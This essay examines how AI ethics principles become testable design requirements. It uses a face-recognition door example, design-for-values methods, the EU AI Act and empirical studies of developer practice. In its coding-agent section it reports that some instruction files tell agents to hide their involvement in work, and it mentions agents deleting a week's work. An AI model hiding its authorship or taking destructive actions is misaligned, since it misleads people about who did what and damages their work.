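Lundgren replies that guidelines need outside enforcement, such as a law or a binding public promise that customers can sue over. This seems right, so lack of enforcement is a separate problem from abstraction. New York's rules for hiring tools were specific but had little effect while hardly anyone checked compliance. Conversely, a regulator with real powers can enforce a fairly vague standard, as the FTC did against Rite Aid.

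Munn also calls the principles dangerous because they divert money and experts from better work. He does not estimate how much they divert, or show that companies would otherwise have used these resources for anything useful. He proposes thinking more broadly, about justice and the communities that AI affects most, and more narrowly, about accuracy and audits. Lundgren points out that many guidelines already ask for both.

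One of Munn's own examples weakens his case. He recommends an auditing method by Raji and colleagues, in which developers check their work at each stage. But *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), which proposed the method, uses a company's declared principles as the audit standard because firmer standards are missing. An auditor who measures refusal rates needs a reason to compare group A with group B, and the principle of non-discrimination provides one.

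Another defence of principles is that they can change a profession's habits even if they never settle a case. Doctors once assumed they knew best. Now that medical schools teach respect for patients' choices, a doctor who treats consent as just a signature risks the disapproval of colleagues. A doctor who believes in the principle will explain the options properly without a rule about how long to spend. An engineer who had absorbed non-discrimination in the same way might compare refusal rates between groups without being asked.

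This is plausible for medicine, but it depends on the teaching and social pressure that Munn finds missing in technology. It also makes the value of principles an empirical question, and the early evidence was discouraging. In one experiment that Munn cites, software developers whom researchers told to consider their professional code made much the same decisions as those who were not told to.

### The opposite complaint

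In *Why putting artificial intelligence ethics into practice is not enough*, Wang and Blok (2025) consider it essential to put principles into design practice, but warn that doing so can focus attention on single products. Harms that are hidden, slow or built into wider social arrangements then go unexamined.

Suppose a new door fails to open 1% of the time for residents in both groups, keeps no log, stores each face on the resident's own phone and comes with a caretaker who answers the bell. It might meet every requirement a design team could write, but the landlord would still have chosen it and the tenants could not have refused it, perhaps because flats in the city are scarce. If only cheap rented blocks have such doors, no setting on the door can change the fact that poorer people have to show their faces to a machine to get home and richer people do not.

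Herzog and Blank (2024), in *A systemic perspective on bridging the principles-to-practice gap*, distrust organisations' reasons for wanting clear, actionable rules. Some organisations want to speed up adoption or win trust, and some hire ethics experts to supply the answers. Herzog and Blank think this tends to reduce ethics to rearranging technical details. They want the people concerned, including those with first-hand knowledge of the situation, to work together, with organised support, to decide what a principle means in their setting. Lumbreras, Vestrucci and Weir (2025), in *AI Ethics Beyond Compliance*, also worry that ethics could shrink to following rules.

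Others would start with politics. Mühlhoff's *Power Aware Ethics of AI Manifesto* (2025) calls for an ethics of AI that analyses power, exploitation and inequality. *From technology to democracy* (2026) argues that ethical concerns cannot be separated from who takes part in decisions and whose values count.

These critics are right that design requirements have a limit, because requirements describe how a system should behave and so assume there will be one. But the critics' own advice is even more abstract than the principles. An electrician cannot work out from an analysis of power where to put the lamp, and members of B need it moved this week. The two kinds of question can be asked at different times. Residents could discuss whether they want the door before the landlord signs a contract, when they can still say no, and argue about refusal rates afterwards if they say yes. The danger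 that Wang and Blok describe arises when a team starts with the refusal rates and never asks whether residents want the door.

### Which criticisms survive

Even a vague principle has meaning, because it rules out some designs and gives auditors a reason to look for certain faults. The lack of a ranking among the principles is a weak objection to them, because a fixed ranking would work badly.

The criticism that a list of principles is not enough to choose between reasonable designs still holds, and defenders such as Lundgren largely accept it. Mittelstadt's argument, as he made it, also holds. Somebody has to make the choice, defend it and answer for it, and outside medicine there is often nobody with that job. Max's demand is probably the most useful to a landlord or a vendor, because it takes so little effort to meet. The landlord could write down, next to the word "fairness" in his policy,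 the refusal rate at which he would admit that the door was unfair.

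## How is a principle turned into a design requirement?

The word "fairness" does not determine a maximum refusal rate, so somebody has to choose one before the landlord can write it down as a requirement. Philosophers and engineers have developed methods that split this work into steps, so that other people can see where each choice was made and object to it.

### Values, norms and design requirements

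The Dutch philosopher Ibo van de Poel proposed one of the best-known methods, the values hierarchy, in 2013. It has three levels, with values such as privacy at the top. Norms are in the middle and specify what people must do to respect a value in a particular setting. Design requirements are at the bottom and can be tested.

Delft Design for Values (2018) recounts one of Van de Poel's examples, housing for chickens. EU law on cages for laying hens fits the pattern well. The value is animal welfare, one norm is that hens should have enough room, and the design requirement is at least 750 square centimetres of cage for each hen, about a fifth more than a sheet of A4 paper. An inspector can check this with a tape measure, but measuring doesn't show whether that is enough room, and many animal welfare campaigners think it is far too little.

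Designers move down a level by asking what would count as meeting the value or norm above, and up a level by asking "for the sake of what" (van de Poel's phrase) a feature is there.

The upward question, which asks what a design choice is for, is useful for systems that nobody designed with ethics in mind. An engineer at the vendor probably chose the door's cutoff to keep strangers out, for the sake of residents' security. If the vendor has no requirement for letting residents in, that would help explain why nobody noticed group B's 4%.

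Each step from a value to a norm to a design requirement involves a choice. *How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, a guide for the EU connected-farming project IoF2020, describes these steps as translations, not deductions. Its example starts from autonomy, moves to the norm that designers should not steer users' decisions, and ends with requirements such as showing users the pros and cons of each option. Two designers could both meet that requirement while showing different pros and cons, so it is not quite specific enough for a test to decide whether a design meets it.

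Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven (2023), in *Design for values and conceptual engineering*, say that the definition of the value also matters and that people often overlook this. Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, gives the example of a health app. A designer who understands privacy as secrecy will collect as little data as possible and delete it after a while. One who understands it as control will build a screen where users choose who sees what. One who follows Nissenbaum's contextual integrity will fix in advance which data may go to whom. All three apps respect privacy in some sense.

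### The three principles at the door

Suppose the landlord and a residents' committee work through the hierarchy together, starting with non-discrimination. They agree on the norm that the door should be about equally reliable for both groups, and that the vendor may not achieve this by making it less reliable for group A.

To turn this into a requirement, they have to define a wrongful refusal. They decide that an attempt starts when a resident stops in front of the camera and counts as a wrongful refusal if the door has not opened after five seconds. Without a time limit, the vendor could let the software keep trying for a minute and report almost no refusals.

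They can then use the ten-day test, with 50 volunteers and 2,000 attempts per group. The requirement might be that the door wrongly refuses each group at most 30 times (1.5%), and group B at most 10 times more than group A (half a percentage point). That gap would mean about seven extra refusals a year for a member of group B, compared with about 44 now.

The current door would produce about 20 refusals for A and 80 for B, so it would fail. If a vendor halved B's refusal rate to 2%, the door would produce about 40 refusals for B and would probably still fail, but the vendor would then know that halving the rate was not enough.

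A maximum gap of zero would be a mistake, because luck alone produces differences. With a limit of 10, a door that refuses both groups 1% of the time would still fail about one test in twenty, and a door with refusal rates of 1% and 2% would pass about one in ten. The true risk of a wrong verdict is higher, because software tends to refuse the same few faces repeatedly, and 50 volunteers may not include them. A longer test would make fewer mistakes but would cost more and keep the volunteers' data for longer. Whoever sets the limit is therefore also deciding how often good doors fail and bad doors pass.

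A door that opened for everybody would satisfy both limits, so the list also needs a requirement for security, which is not one of the three principles. The software compares each face with all 1,000 residents. At the cutoff in NIST's tests, which gives about three false matches in 100,000 comparisons, roughly 3% of strangers would get in on the first try. If the committee wants fewer than 1%, a tester could ask 300 strangers to try the door. If none gets in, the tester can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%.

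A cutoff strict enough for that would also refuse more residents. Van de Poel describes four ways of handling a conflict between values: putting both on one scale and finding the best total, setting a minimum for each, specifying one of the values differently, and inventing a design that avoids the conflict. The limits above are minimums. A vendor might instead invent a design that stores each face only on the resident's own phone or card, which would remove the central store of faces. The door would then compare a visitor with one picture instead of 1,000, and a thief with a stolen card would have about a 0.003% chance of getting in at the same cutoff. The vendor could therefore loosen the cutoff considerably, which would reduce refusals in both groups.

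For privacy, the committee first has to choose a conception. Secrecy would mean that the door logs no successful entries, and control would mean that each resident decides whether it logs theirs. Suppose the committee chooses contextual integrity, because some residents want a record in case of burglary. The norm is that the log may be used only to investigate break-ins. One requirement is that the system deletes every entry after 30 days, including from backups. Another is that nobody can open the log without a burglary report number, and that the system records each search. An auditor can look for older entries on a random day and compare the searches with the reports.

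Asking what a requirement is for can also show that it has lost its purpose. The log is kept for 30 days to help residents who come back from holiday to find their flat burgled. If nobody has needed the log for that in three years, the committee should probably get rid of it.

For accountability, the norm is that somebody with authority helps a resident whom the door has refused, explains the mistake and faces consequences if it continues. The requirements might be:

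- A named person on duty opens the door within five minutes of a ring, at any hour.
- The landlord answers written complaints within seven days.
- If the door fails a test and the landlord has not repaired it within 30 days, the committee can switch off face recognition and residents use keys.

A committee member could test the bell with 20 unannounced rings a month, and the landlord would pass if the person on duty met the five-minute limit at least 19 times. Staffing the bell takes 168 hours a week, more than four full-time jobs, though several buildings could share one service. The landlord will want a longer limit, and a resident with a walking frame will want a shorter one.

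| Step | The value judgement | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-discrimination to norm | Equal reliability matters, and giving everybody the same test is not enough | Legislators and judges in part, then the committee and the landlord |
| Norm to refusal limits | Ten extra refusals in 2,000 are tolerable | The committee and the landlord, with the tester's advice on chance |
| Privacy to norm | A log for burglaries is worth having | The residents, whose movements it records |
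| Norm to 30 days | Two weeks away is a normal holiday, and later discoveries do not justify keeping more | The committee and the landlord, within data protection law |
| Accountability to norm | The landlord should answer to residents as well as to a regulator | The landlord, unless a law or the lease obliges him |
| Norm to five minutes | Five minutes outside is acceptable, and a shorter wait is not worth the cost | The landlord, who pays, and the committee, whose members wait |

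### Who should be in the room

This assumes a committee with some influence, which many buildings lack. If nobody raises these questions, the engineer who picks the default settings makes most of these judgements, probably without noticing.

Van de Poel warns that even if everybody is invited, a negotiated compromise may reflect the views of the powerful. He also warns that designers cannot simply accept whatever values people express, since some people value discrimination. He recommends asking whether there are good reasons for a value, possibly through joint discussion. Designers can also look for features that nearly everyone wants, which they should usually include, and features that some people strongly oppose, which they should avoid. At the door, for example, nearly everyone would want a bell, but some people would probably strongly oppose a screen that shows "unknown person" to the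 neighbours.

People can agree on a requirement without sharing values. The landlord might accept deletion after 30 days because a smaller log reduces liability, while the residents accept it because they dislike the log. Van de Poel borrows the philosopher John Rawls's term "overlapping consensus" for this. Agreement is therefore easier to reach than the dispute over "fairness" would suggest, although it may break down when somebody wants to change the 30-day limit.

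Amsterdam Economic Board's *Value hierarchy* applies the method to Tada, a set of values for the responsible use of data. It compares a meeting of all interest groups, which takes a lot of work, with a small group that records how it derived requirements from each value. One participant suggested keeping that record online and updating it over time. For a block of flats, a small group with a public record seems more realistic, as long as some of its members belong to group B.

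### Methods that organisations offer

The SHERPA project's *Guidelines for the Ethical Development of AI and Big Data Systems*, by Brey, Lundgren and colleagues, is among the most detailed sets of guidelines for developers. It draws on the EU expert group's seven requirements and on 25 existing documents chosen from more than 70. It divides each requirement into sub-requirements and then into numbered items, and assigns the items to phases of a standard process for data projects, from setting business goals to putting the system into use.

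The process starts with a check of the business goal. If the goal conflicts with the ethical requirements and cannot be changed, as with covert surveillance, Brey and colleagues tell the developers to stop the project. A landlord whose real aim was to catch tenants subletting would have to admit it at this point, before anyone discussed refusal rates.

SHERPA's *Guidelines for Ethical Development and Use of SIS* contrasts this approach with merely declaring that AI should be unbiased. The items are more specific than that, but most still need another step to become design requirements. Under item 16, developers should ensure that "if the system fails it does so safely". When the door's server crashes, a door that stays locked leaves 1,000 people outside, and one that unlocks lets in burglars. Either could count as safe, depending on whose safety the designer has in mind. Brey and colleagues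 accept that developers may not be able to use the guidelines directly, and intend them for managers and ethics officers, who would have to train the developers.

Small changes in wording can change who a requirement covers. The first draft of the item on bias called for redress and feedback from "end-users", meaning the individuals who deal with a system. The later version uses "users", which the guidelines define as the organisations that run it. Read literally, this means that in rented housing the feedback would come from the landlord and not the residents. The change may be a slip, since other items cover redress for anyone harmed, but a vendor could rely on the literal wording to save money.

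The EU expert group's Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (2020) turns the group's seven requirements into questions that an organisation answers about its own system, such as whether people have a way to report bias. The list is quick to use and suits organisations that have never thought about these subjects. However, an organisation can truthfully answer "yes" to the question about reporting bias even if nobody reads the reports.

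IEEE 7000, a standard that the engineers' association published in 2021, sets out a design process. A team describes the system and its setting, asks the people concerned which values are at stake, ranks those values, and derives requirements from them. It must keep a register that links each requirement to a value, much like a written values hierarchy. The standard sets no limits of its own, so two companies could both follow it and design the same product differently.

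LINDDUN, a method developed at KU Leuven in Belgium, covers only privacy. The analyst draws a diagram of how data move through a system and then checks each part for seven kinds of threat, whose initials form the name: linking, identifying, non-repudiation, detecting, data disclosure, unawareness and non-compliance. Non-repudiation means that people cannot deny having done something. Security engineers usually want this, but LINDDUN treats it as a threat, since a door's entry log could prove to a resident's husband that she came home at three. However, she could also use the log to prove that the door had refused to let her in. LINDDUN is good at finding such threats, but the analyst still has to decide which matter most.

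An impact assessment starts with the people a system may affect. EU data protection law requires one for high-risk uses of personal data, which almost certainly include a database of 1,000 faces. The operator must describe the system, justify its necessity, assess the risks to people and plan measures against them. Canada's federal government uses a more mechanical version. Departments answer a questionnaire about an automated decision system, and the score places the system at one of four levels, each with its own duties, such as getting an outside review or having a person make the decision. This leaves less to the operator's judgement because officials chose the scoring rules in advance.

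| Method | What the landlord or vendor ends up with | What somebody still has to decide at the door |
|---|---|---|
| SHERPA's guidelines | A long set of instructions for each phase of a project | Whether the door fails locked or unlocked |
| EU assessment list | Answers that show where nobody has done anything | Whether the answers are good enough |
| IEEE 7000 | Ranked values and a register of requirements | Every limit, such as ten extra refusals |
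| LINDDUN | A list of privacy threats and possible defences | Whether to keep proof of each entry |
| Impact assessment | A document on risks and planned measures | How much remaining risk residents should bear |

Several of these methods would have led someone to ask for a limit on extra refusals, though none would have produced the figure of ten. An organisation with little time could reasonably start with an impact assessment, which the law may require anyway, and then use the hierarchy to turn its planned measures into requirements.

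### How the EU's AI Act specifies principles

Legislators can also turn principles into specific requirements, and the EU's AI Act is the most detailed attempt to do this for AI. It bans some uses, and most of its duties concern high-risk systems, such as many hiring tools. Articles 9 to 15 set out the main duties of the systems' makers.

| Subject | What the maker must do | What the wording leaves open |
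|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Look for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life, and reduce them | How much remaining risk is acceptable |
| Data (Article 10) | Use "sufficiently representative" data and look for bias | How many people from a minority are sufficient |
| Documents and logs (Articles 11 and 12) | Document the system and make it record events automatically | How much detail to record |
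| Instructions (Article 13) | Tell operators how accurate the system is, where appropriate also for particular groups | When it is appropriate to give figures for groups |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Enable people to understand, override and stop the system | How fast they must be able to step in |
| Accuracy (Article 15) | Reach an appropriate level of accuracy and state it | The level |

In van de Poel's terms, most of these duties are norms. They are far more specific than "fairness" or "accountability", and a company that keeps no logs has clearly broken one of them. But none of the duties in the table specifies a percentage.

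These duties probably wouldn't apply to the door. Biometrics is on the Act's list of high-risk fields, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes, but the Act's preamble exempts systems that only confirm identity to give people access to premises. The case for exemption would be weaker if the landlord also used the cameras to track who comes and goes. He could still ask the vendor to accept the duties in their contract, and the most valuable would be the duty to supply figures for each group.

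One duty that would not suit him requires operators of high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. If this duty covered the log of entries, the log would hold about 730,000 entries instead of 120,000. Legislators wanted records for investigating failures, while the residents' committee wanted entries deleted so that nobody could study residents' habits. A separate log of refusals, with codes in place of names, would allow failures to be investigated with much less data.

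### Standards and the timetable

Any specific percentages will come from technical standards. Under the AI Act, a company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal duty. Private standards bodies write these standards at the European Commission's request, and the presumption applies once the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

In May 2023, the European Commission asked standards bodies to write AI standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a later one, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The EU then postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, partly because companies could not prepare without the standards.

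| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, but not the high-risk duties |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on systems that make sexual images of people without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in listed fields, such as employment and biometrics |
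| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices |

One harmonised standard, EN 18286, is ready. It covers quality management, meaning how a company organises, documents and checks its work on AI. The standards bodies published it in July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. A vendor could have an excellent quality management system and still have a door that refuses group B 4% of the time, so CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), an announcement from the two bodies responsible, exaggerates when it says that the standard "changes everything". Standards closer to the door's problems are still under development. The one on risk management, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), was a draft out for comment in May.

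The committees that write these standards make value judgements as well as technical ones. The European Commission, replying to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, described standard-setting as private, "market driven and consensus-based". Commission officials attend meetings as non-voting observers. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard that does not match the law, but it cannot rewrite the technical content. The European Commission (2025) acknowledged in a letter to the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory that most participants still came from industry, and called this a "functional feature" of highly technical work.

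That defence is partly right, because a committee without engineers might demand a test that nobody can carry out. But engineers alone should not decide how large a gap between groups is tolerable, and the people disadvantaged by it are unlikely to attend the meetings. Corporate Europe Observatory asked for publication of the experts' affiliations and the minutes, and complained to the Ombudsman. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudsman asked the Commission for more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

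### The box-ticking objection

Many critics expect requirements to turn into box-ticking, in which a company does what the test measures and forgets why. This is a real risk, because the vendor could tune the software to the faces of the 100 volunteers and pass the test without helping the other 900 residents. Similarly, a farmer can meet a requirement of 750 square centimetres per hen even if the hens live badly in other ways.

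A demand that nobody can test is hard to enforce, because somebody has to make it specific before a court or regulator can apply it. The FTC did enforce a vague standard against Rite Aid, but only three years after the cameras had gone. The residents are better off if somebody does this before the door shuts them out.

The objection is also stronger against some checklist items than others. Anyone who has thought about bias for a minute can truthfully tick a box for having considered it. But if the item is that the door refused group B at most ten times more than group A, a different tester could repeat the count and show it to be false.

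To make the test harder to game, the committee could pick new volunteers each time and not tell the vendor who they are. It could also repeat the test every year, since van de Poel expects values and circumstances to change after a system goes into use. Above all, it should keep the norm written next to the requirement. If the door passes the test but still refuses a woman whenever she wears a headscarf, she can point to the norm, and the committee can include women who wear headscarves in the next test.

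## Do principles change what designers build?

A norm written next to a requirement helps residents only if the people who build the product act on it. Researchers have studied whether they do through experiments, interviews with staff, and documents that developers write about their own work. They have found far more attention to ethics than a few years ago, but little evidence on whether this attention changes the products.

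### The ACM code of ethics

Munn's evidence against ethical codes includes an experiment with the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computing. The ACM intends its current code as a basis for ethical decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether it serves that purpose.

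Researchers asked 63 software engineering students and 105 American professionals to imagine that they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. The rest read that the ACM code of ethics was the backbone, and saw a short version of it. Everyone then responded to 11 scenarios, seven adapted from programmers' posts on a web forum and four from an older study of business ethics. In one, a developer who needs more time can copy the company's data to a personal hard drive or stay late at work. Participants chose one of two actions or said they were unsure.

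The code made no statistically significant difference in any scenario, for students or for professionals. Leaving out two students who had barely looked at the code did not change the result.

This is weaker evidence against codes than it first appears. The comparison group had also read that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment compared a code with a general appeal to ethics rather than with no mention of ethics. Some scenarios also left little room for improvement. In the hard drive scenario, 84% of professionals in both groups chose to stay late.

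The study was also small, with 49 professionals in one group and 56 in the other. In a scenario that divided people evenly, it could reliably detect only differences of about 27 percentage points or more. In a scenario about collecting users' data, 59% of the professionals who saw the code chose one of the options, compared with 46% of those who did not. That gap may be due to chance, since 11 scenarios will usually produce a few such gaps, or to a real effect that the study was too small to confirm. Finally, the study recorded only what participants said they would do, which is not always what people do.

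Another scenario involved writing software that evades a test, as Volkswagen did to hide its diesel cars' emissions. By the published counts, 43% of professionals who had seen the code of ethics said they would write the software, as did 38% of those who had not. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal said they would. McNamara and colleagues suggest that well-known news stories might influence developers where a code of ethics does not. That is possible, but students who follow the news may differ from their classmates in other ways, and only one professional mentioned the scandal.

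Earlier experiments in other fields had mixed results, and several found that people who had seen a code of ethics made fewer unethical choices. In the announcement from NC State (2018), the researchers' university, Murphy-Hill still called maintaining a code admirable, but asked what else the profession could do.

### What 400 engineers built

For a later paper, *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) had about 400 AI engineers each develop a program to predict people's performance in mathematics. They randomly varied the engineers' incentives, training data, awareness of AI ethics and technical knowledge of it. They then tested the programs by comparing 8.2 million predictions with the actual performance of 20,000 people.

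Biased predictions came mostly from biased training data. Better data helped partly because of its content, but a third of the benefit came from engineers working harder and responding more to incentives when they had better data.

Suppose the same proportions held for the door, and better photographs of group B cut the group's false rejection rate from 4% to 1%. Two of those three percentage points would come from the photographs themselves, and one from engineers putting more effort into the software because the photographs were good. An engineer who accepts the principle of non-discrimination but has to use the old photographs could probably achieve little of this reduction, and the person who decides whether to pay for new ones may never have read the principle.

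### What people in industry report

Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of people who develop AI in companies. "Responsible AI" is the industry's name for work on fairness, privacy, safety and similar concerns. Much had changed over those years, but each improvement came with a problem.

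| Practice | Studies up to about 2022 | More recent studies | What still goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Many developers did not think fairness was relevant to their work | Most can explain why it matters | Few have the training to act on it |
| Fairness testing | Occasional, often after bad publicity | Many companies have set procedures | Staff misunderstand the measures |
| Documentation | Often missing | Designated staff do it, sometimes as part of their performance targets | It can become form-filling |
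| Toolkits and checklists | Few people had heard of the toolkits | Teams use them and adapt them | Most are too general for a particular product |

One researcher interviewed 26 people in 2020 and again in 2023, and they described a shift towards taking AI ethics seriously. This is more convincing than comparing two surveys of different people, which is how another study concluded that concern for fairness had grown. Even so, the 26 may have learned from three years of news coverage what a thoughtful developer is supposed to say.

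Privacy ranked first in all four surveys in the review that compared concerns. Deng and colleagues link this to privacy laws such as the GDPR, which European staff often mention as the source of what they know. Fairness ranked fairly high in two of the surveys and lower in the other two. No equally well-known law has made every software company consider fairness, so the pattern is consistent with the idea that laws get more attention than principles.

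The same obstacles recurred across the 161 papers. More than 120 reported that people lacked the necessary expertise, and more than 120 reported that companies gave the work low priority. More than 100 found that the available guidelines and tools were too abstract for daily use.

These counts reflect how often researchers hear about each problem, not how many companies have it. Only nine studies included participants from Asia, and most of the studies reviewed were about older kinds of AI rather than systems that generate text and images. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, which might incline them to see progress, though the obstacles they list reflect poorly on the industry.

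### Two controlled experiments in 161 studies

Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments, so the review cannot show that principles caused any of the improvements in the table. In the same years, regulators imposed the first large fines under the GDPR, journalists exposed biased systems, companies hired specialists and free toolkits improved. Any of these could have increased fairness testing even if no principles had been published.

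The review also cannot show that the new practices made products better. A developer can truthfully say that her team uses a fairness toolkit even if the team's software still refuses one group four times as often as another. The interviewees are also mostly people willing to discuss ethics for an hour, who are probably not typical of their companies.

Concluding that principles do nothing would be just as unjustified. A principle might help a worried engineer win an argument in a meeting, and a study of 27 people (the average for interviews) would be unlikely to detect the effect on the product. Comparing vendors with and without principles would not settle the matter either, because a large vendor with demanding customers is more likely to have both a published policy and a good set of test photographs.

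### Principles as instructions to coding agents

The instructions programmers write for coding agents show how they make principles concrete. *Ethics by Configuration* covers 40,079 files of such instructions. Accountability appeared in 20.6% of them, privacy and security in 15.1% and fairness in 5.6%. The researchers then read a sample of about 95 files for each principle.

| Principle | Most common kind of rule | What could still be wrong at the door |
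|---|---|---|
| Accountability | The agent must get a person's approval before it acts | Nobody answers a resident who complains |
| Privacy and security | The agent must not leak sensitive data, mostly passwords and access keys | The landlord keeps every entry for five years |
| Fairness | The agent must make text easy to translate, and software accessible to people with disabilities | The door refuses members of B four times as often as members of A |

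Of 95 accountability files, 57 required approval before an action, but only 15 required a review of the result. A programmer at the vendor could approve a change to the door's cutoff without ever checking how it affected group B. Of 15 files that dealt with giving AI credit for its work, six required the agent to hide its involvement, which makes it harder to trace who did what.

None of the 93 fairness files mentions discrimination or bias, which is surprising because the researchers' definition of fairness includes unfair discrimination. A sample of 93 could still miss rare exceptions. If it was representative, up to about 3% of all the fairness files might mention discrimination, or roughly 70 files out of 40,079 in total. Some of the omissions are also reasonable, since the files came from public software projects, and a program that converts dates, for example, is unlikely to discriminate.

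The narrowing favors concerns that affect the project itself. A leaked password or an agent that deletes a week's work hurts the project, whereas biased software mostly hurts people the programmers will never meet. In the samples for all eight principles the researchers studied, 57% named developers, maintainers or other members of the project's community, and only 20% named the software's users or society.

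These files are evidence against the claim that principles are too abstract to use, because developers wrote thousands of specific rules that correspond to the principles. However, the researchers matched the files to principles by content and did not ask why the developers had written them. Programmers kept passwords secret long before anyone published AI principles, so many of the rules would probably exist anyway.

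The researchers also did not test whether agents follow the files. Nearly all the ethical content is ordinary prose, which an agent can ignore. Developers can instead use settings and scripts that block an action automatically, but these and similar technical files made up only 1.4% of the files with ethical content. An automatic block is clearly better than a written instruction for keeping passwords out of published code. It is less clear what a script would block to prevent discrimination, unless somebody has first set a limit such as ten extra refusals in 2,000 attempts.

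### The harms that developers leave out

Developers say more about bias when they describe a finished model. On Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, they can publish a "model card" that explains what a model does and where it may fail. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) collected all 461,181 cards available in July 2024. Only 64,116 (14%) had a section on risks, and about 85% of those sections contained nothing substantive, usually because the developer had left the platform's template unchanged (nearly 53,000 cases). Only about 2% of all the cards therefore described any risks.

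The proportion of model cards with a risk section had fallen from 17% in October 2022. This can be consistent with the finding that documentation has improved, because the number of cards grew about fourteenfold in those two years and anyone can upload a model to Hugging Face, including hobbyists whose work no employer checks.

Rao and colleagues compared the risks on the cards with 869 cases in the AI Incident Database, which collects news reports of harm from AI.

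| Kind of harm | Share of risks that developers mention | Share of reported incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | 27% |
| Faults and limitations of the system | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |
| Economic, social and environmental harm | under 2% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of control | under 1% | 2% |

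The largest gap is in malicious use, especially fraud. In one incident, criminals used faked videos to cheat immigrants in Canada out of thousands of dollars. The closest developer warning that Rao and colleagues quote is that a video model "outputs realistic faces", which would not help anyone prevent fraud. Privacy is also under-represented, and most privacy incidents involved leaks of sensitive information, not attacks on the AI system.

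A vendor who wrote about the door this way would probably mention that the software works less well for some groups, but might not realize that a resident's former partner could use the entry log to follow her.

The comparison has some weaknesses. News reports favour striking stories, so faked videos may be overrepresented in the database. The figures are also shares of a total, so a developer who writes a lot about bias will seem to neglect fraud even if the card has a sensible paragraph on it. Many cards contain text copied from others, and the comparison counts every copy. But these problems are unlikely to explain all of the gap between 4% and 22%.

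The prominence of bias on model cards complicates the finding about coding agents, because it shows that many developers know about the problem. The contrast is only suggestive, since different people wrote the two kinds of document. But a warning on a card takes the developer a minute to write and leaves the problem to whoever uses the model, whereas an instruction to test every version on both groups would give the developer more work.

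### Vague principles, missing skill or missing incentives?

If principles have weak effects, common explanations are that they are too vague to follow, that developers lack the skill to follow them, or that companies give developers no reason to try.

Plenty of evidence suggests that principles often fail to change practice because they are vague. In one survey of more than 1,000 senior executives that Deng and colleagues review, organisations struggled to use large technology companies' guidelines because these did not match the stages of development. *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI* (Rani, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) also found that companies rarely turn ethical guidelines into working procedures, though it drew on only seven interviews and a survey of 51 people, with many participants recruited through personal contacts. But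 vagueness cannot explain everything. About 40% of the professionals in McNamara and colleagues' study said they would write software that evades a test, which is clearly wrong even without a more precise definition of honesty.

A lack of skill best explains some mistakes. In one study in the review, developers tried to remove bias against women by deleting the data on sex, although other data can stand in for it. In another, people ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to justify their model. They had a principle, a tool and apparently some motivation, and still got it wrong. In such cases, a checklist or toolkit may even do harm, because it gives a bad model a respectable-looking report.

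Skill depends partly on money, though, because a company that cannot test for bias can hire someone who can. The studies describe responsible-AI teams as short of staff and time, and many report that managers resist when the work would cost money or delay a launch. Small start-ups have the greatest difficulty. In several studies, teams did more of this work once customers asked for it, and staff often used the threat of regulation to persuade their managers.

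Deng and colleagues warn that incentives can also produce "symbolic compliance", in which a company creates committees and documents that satisfy a regulator without changing the product. Legal scholars had already described this in companies' responses to American laws on discrimination and privacy. Even a legal penalty may have little effect if hardly anyone checks compliance, as New York's audit rules for hiring tools show.

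The three explanations are hard to separate because they occur together. More than 120 of the 161 papers reported missing expertise and more than 120 reported low priority, so at least 81 reported both. In Cowgill and colleagues' experiment, engineers responded more to incentives when they had better data, which suggests that the causes also interact.

Missing incentives are probably the most basic of the three problems, because a company that wants a fair product can pay for training and define fairness itself, while a company that doesn't will have little use for either. This judgement rests on interviews, though, and people explaining why their own work fell short have some reason to blame their managers.

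An experiment could better separate the effects of clearer rules, training and incentives. Eighty teams would each develop software for the door from the same starting point. A random half would have to keep group B's wrongful refusals within ten of group A's in 2,000 attempts, while the other half would be told only to make the door "fair". Separate random halves would get a day's training in testing for bias and a bonus if B's refusal rate is low, giving eight combinations of ten teams each. The same volunteers would then try every door. If the numerical limit helps on its own, vagueness was part of the problem. If it helps only the teams with a bonus, a clearer rule was not enough.

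Giving the same job to 80 copies of a coding agent costs much less than hiring 80 teams. *Ethics by Configuration* suggests tests of roughly this kind to see whether ethical instructions change what agents do. The results would show little about human engineers, who are also affected by fatigue and career ambitions, but they will matter more as agents write more of the code.

Without waiting for the results, the landlord could put the limit of ten extra refusals in the contract, have an independent tester check it, and hold back a fifth of the price until the door passes. The vendor would then have a clear target and a reason to collect better photographs of people in group B, whatever its published principles.
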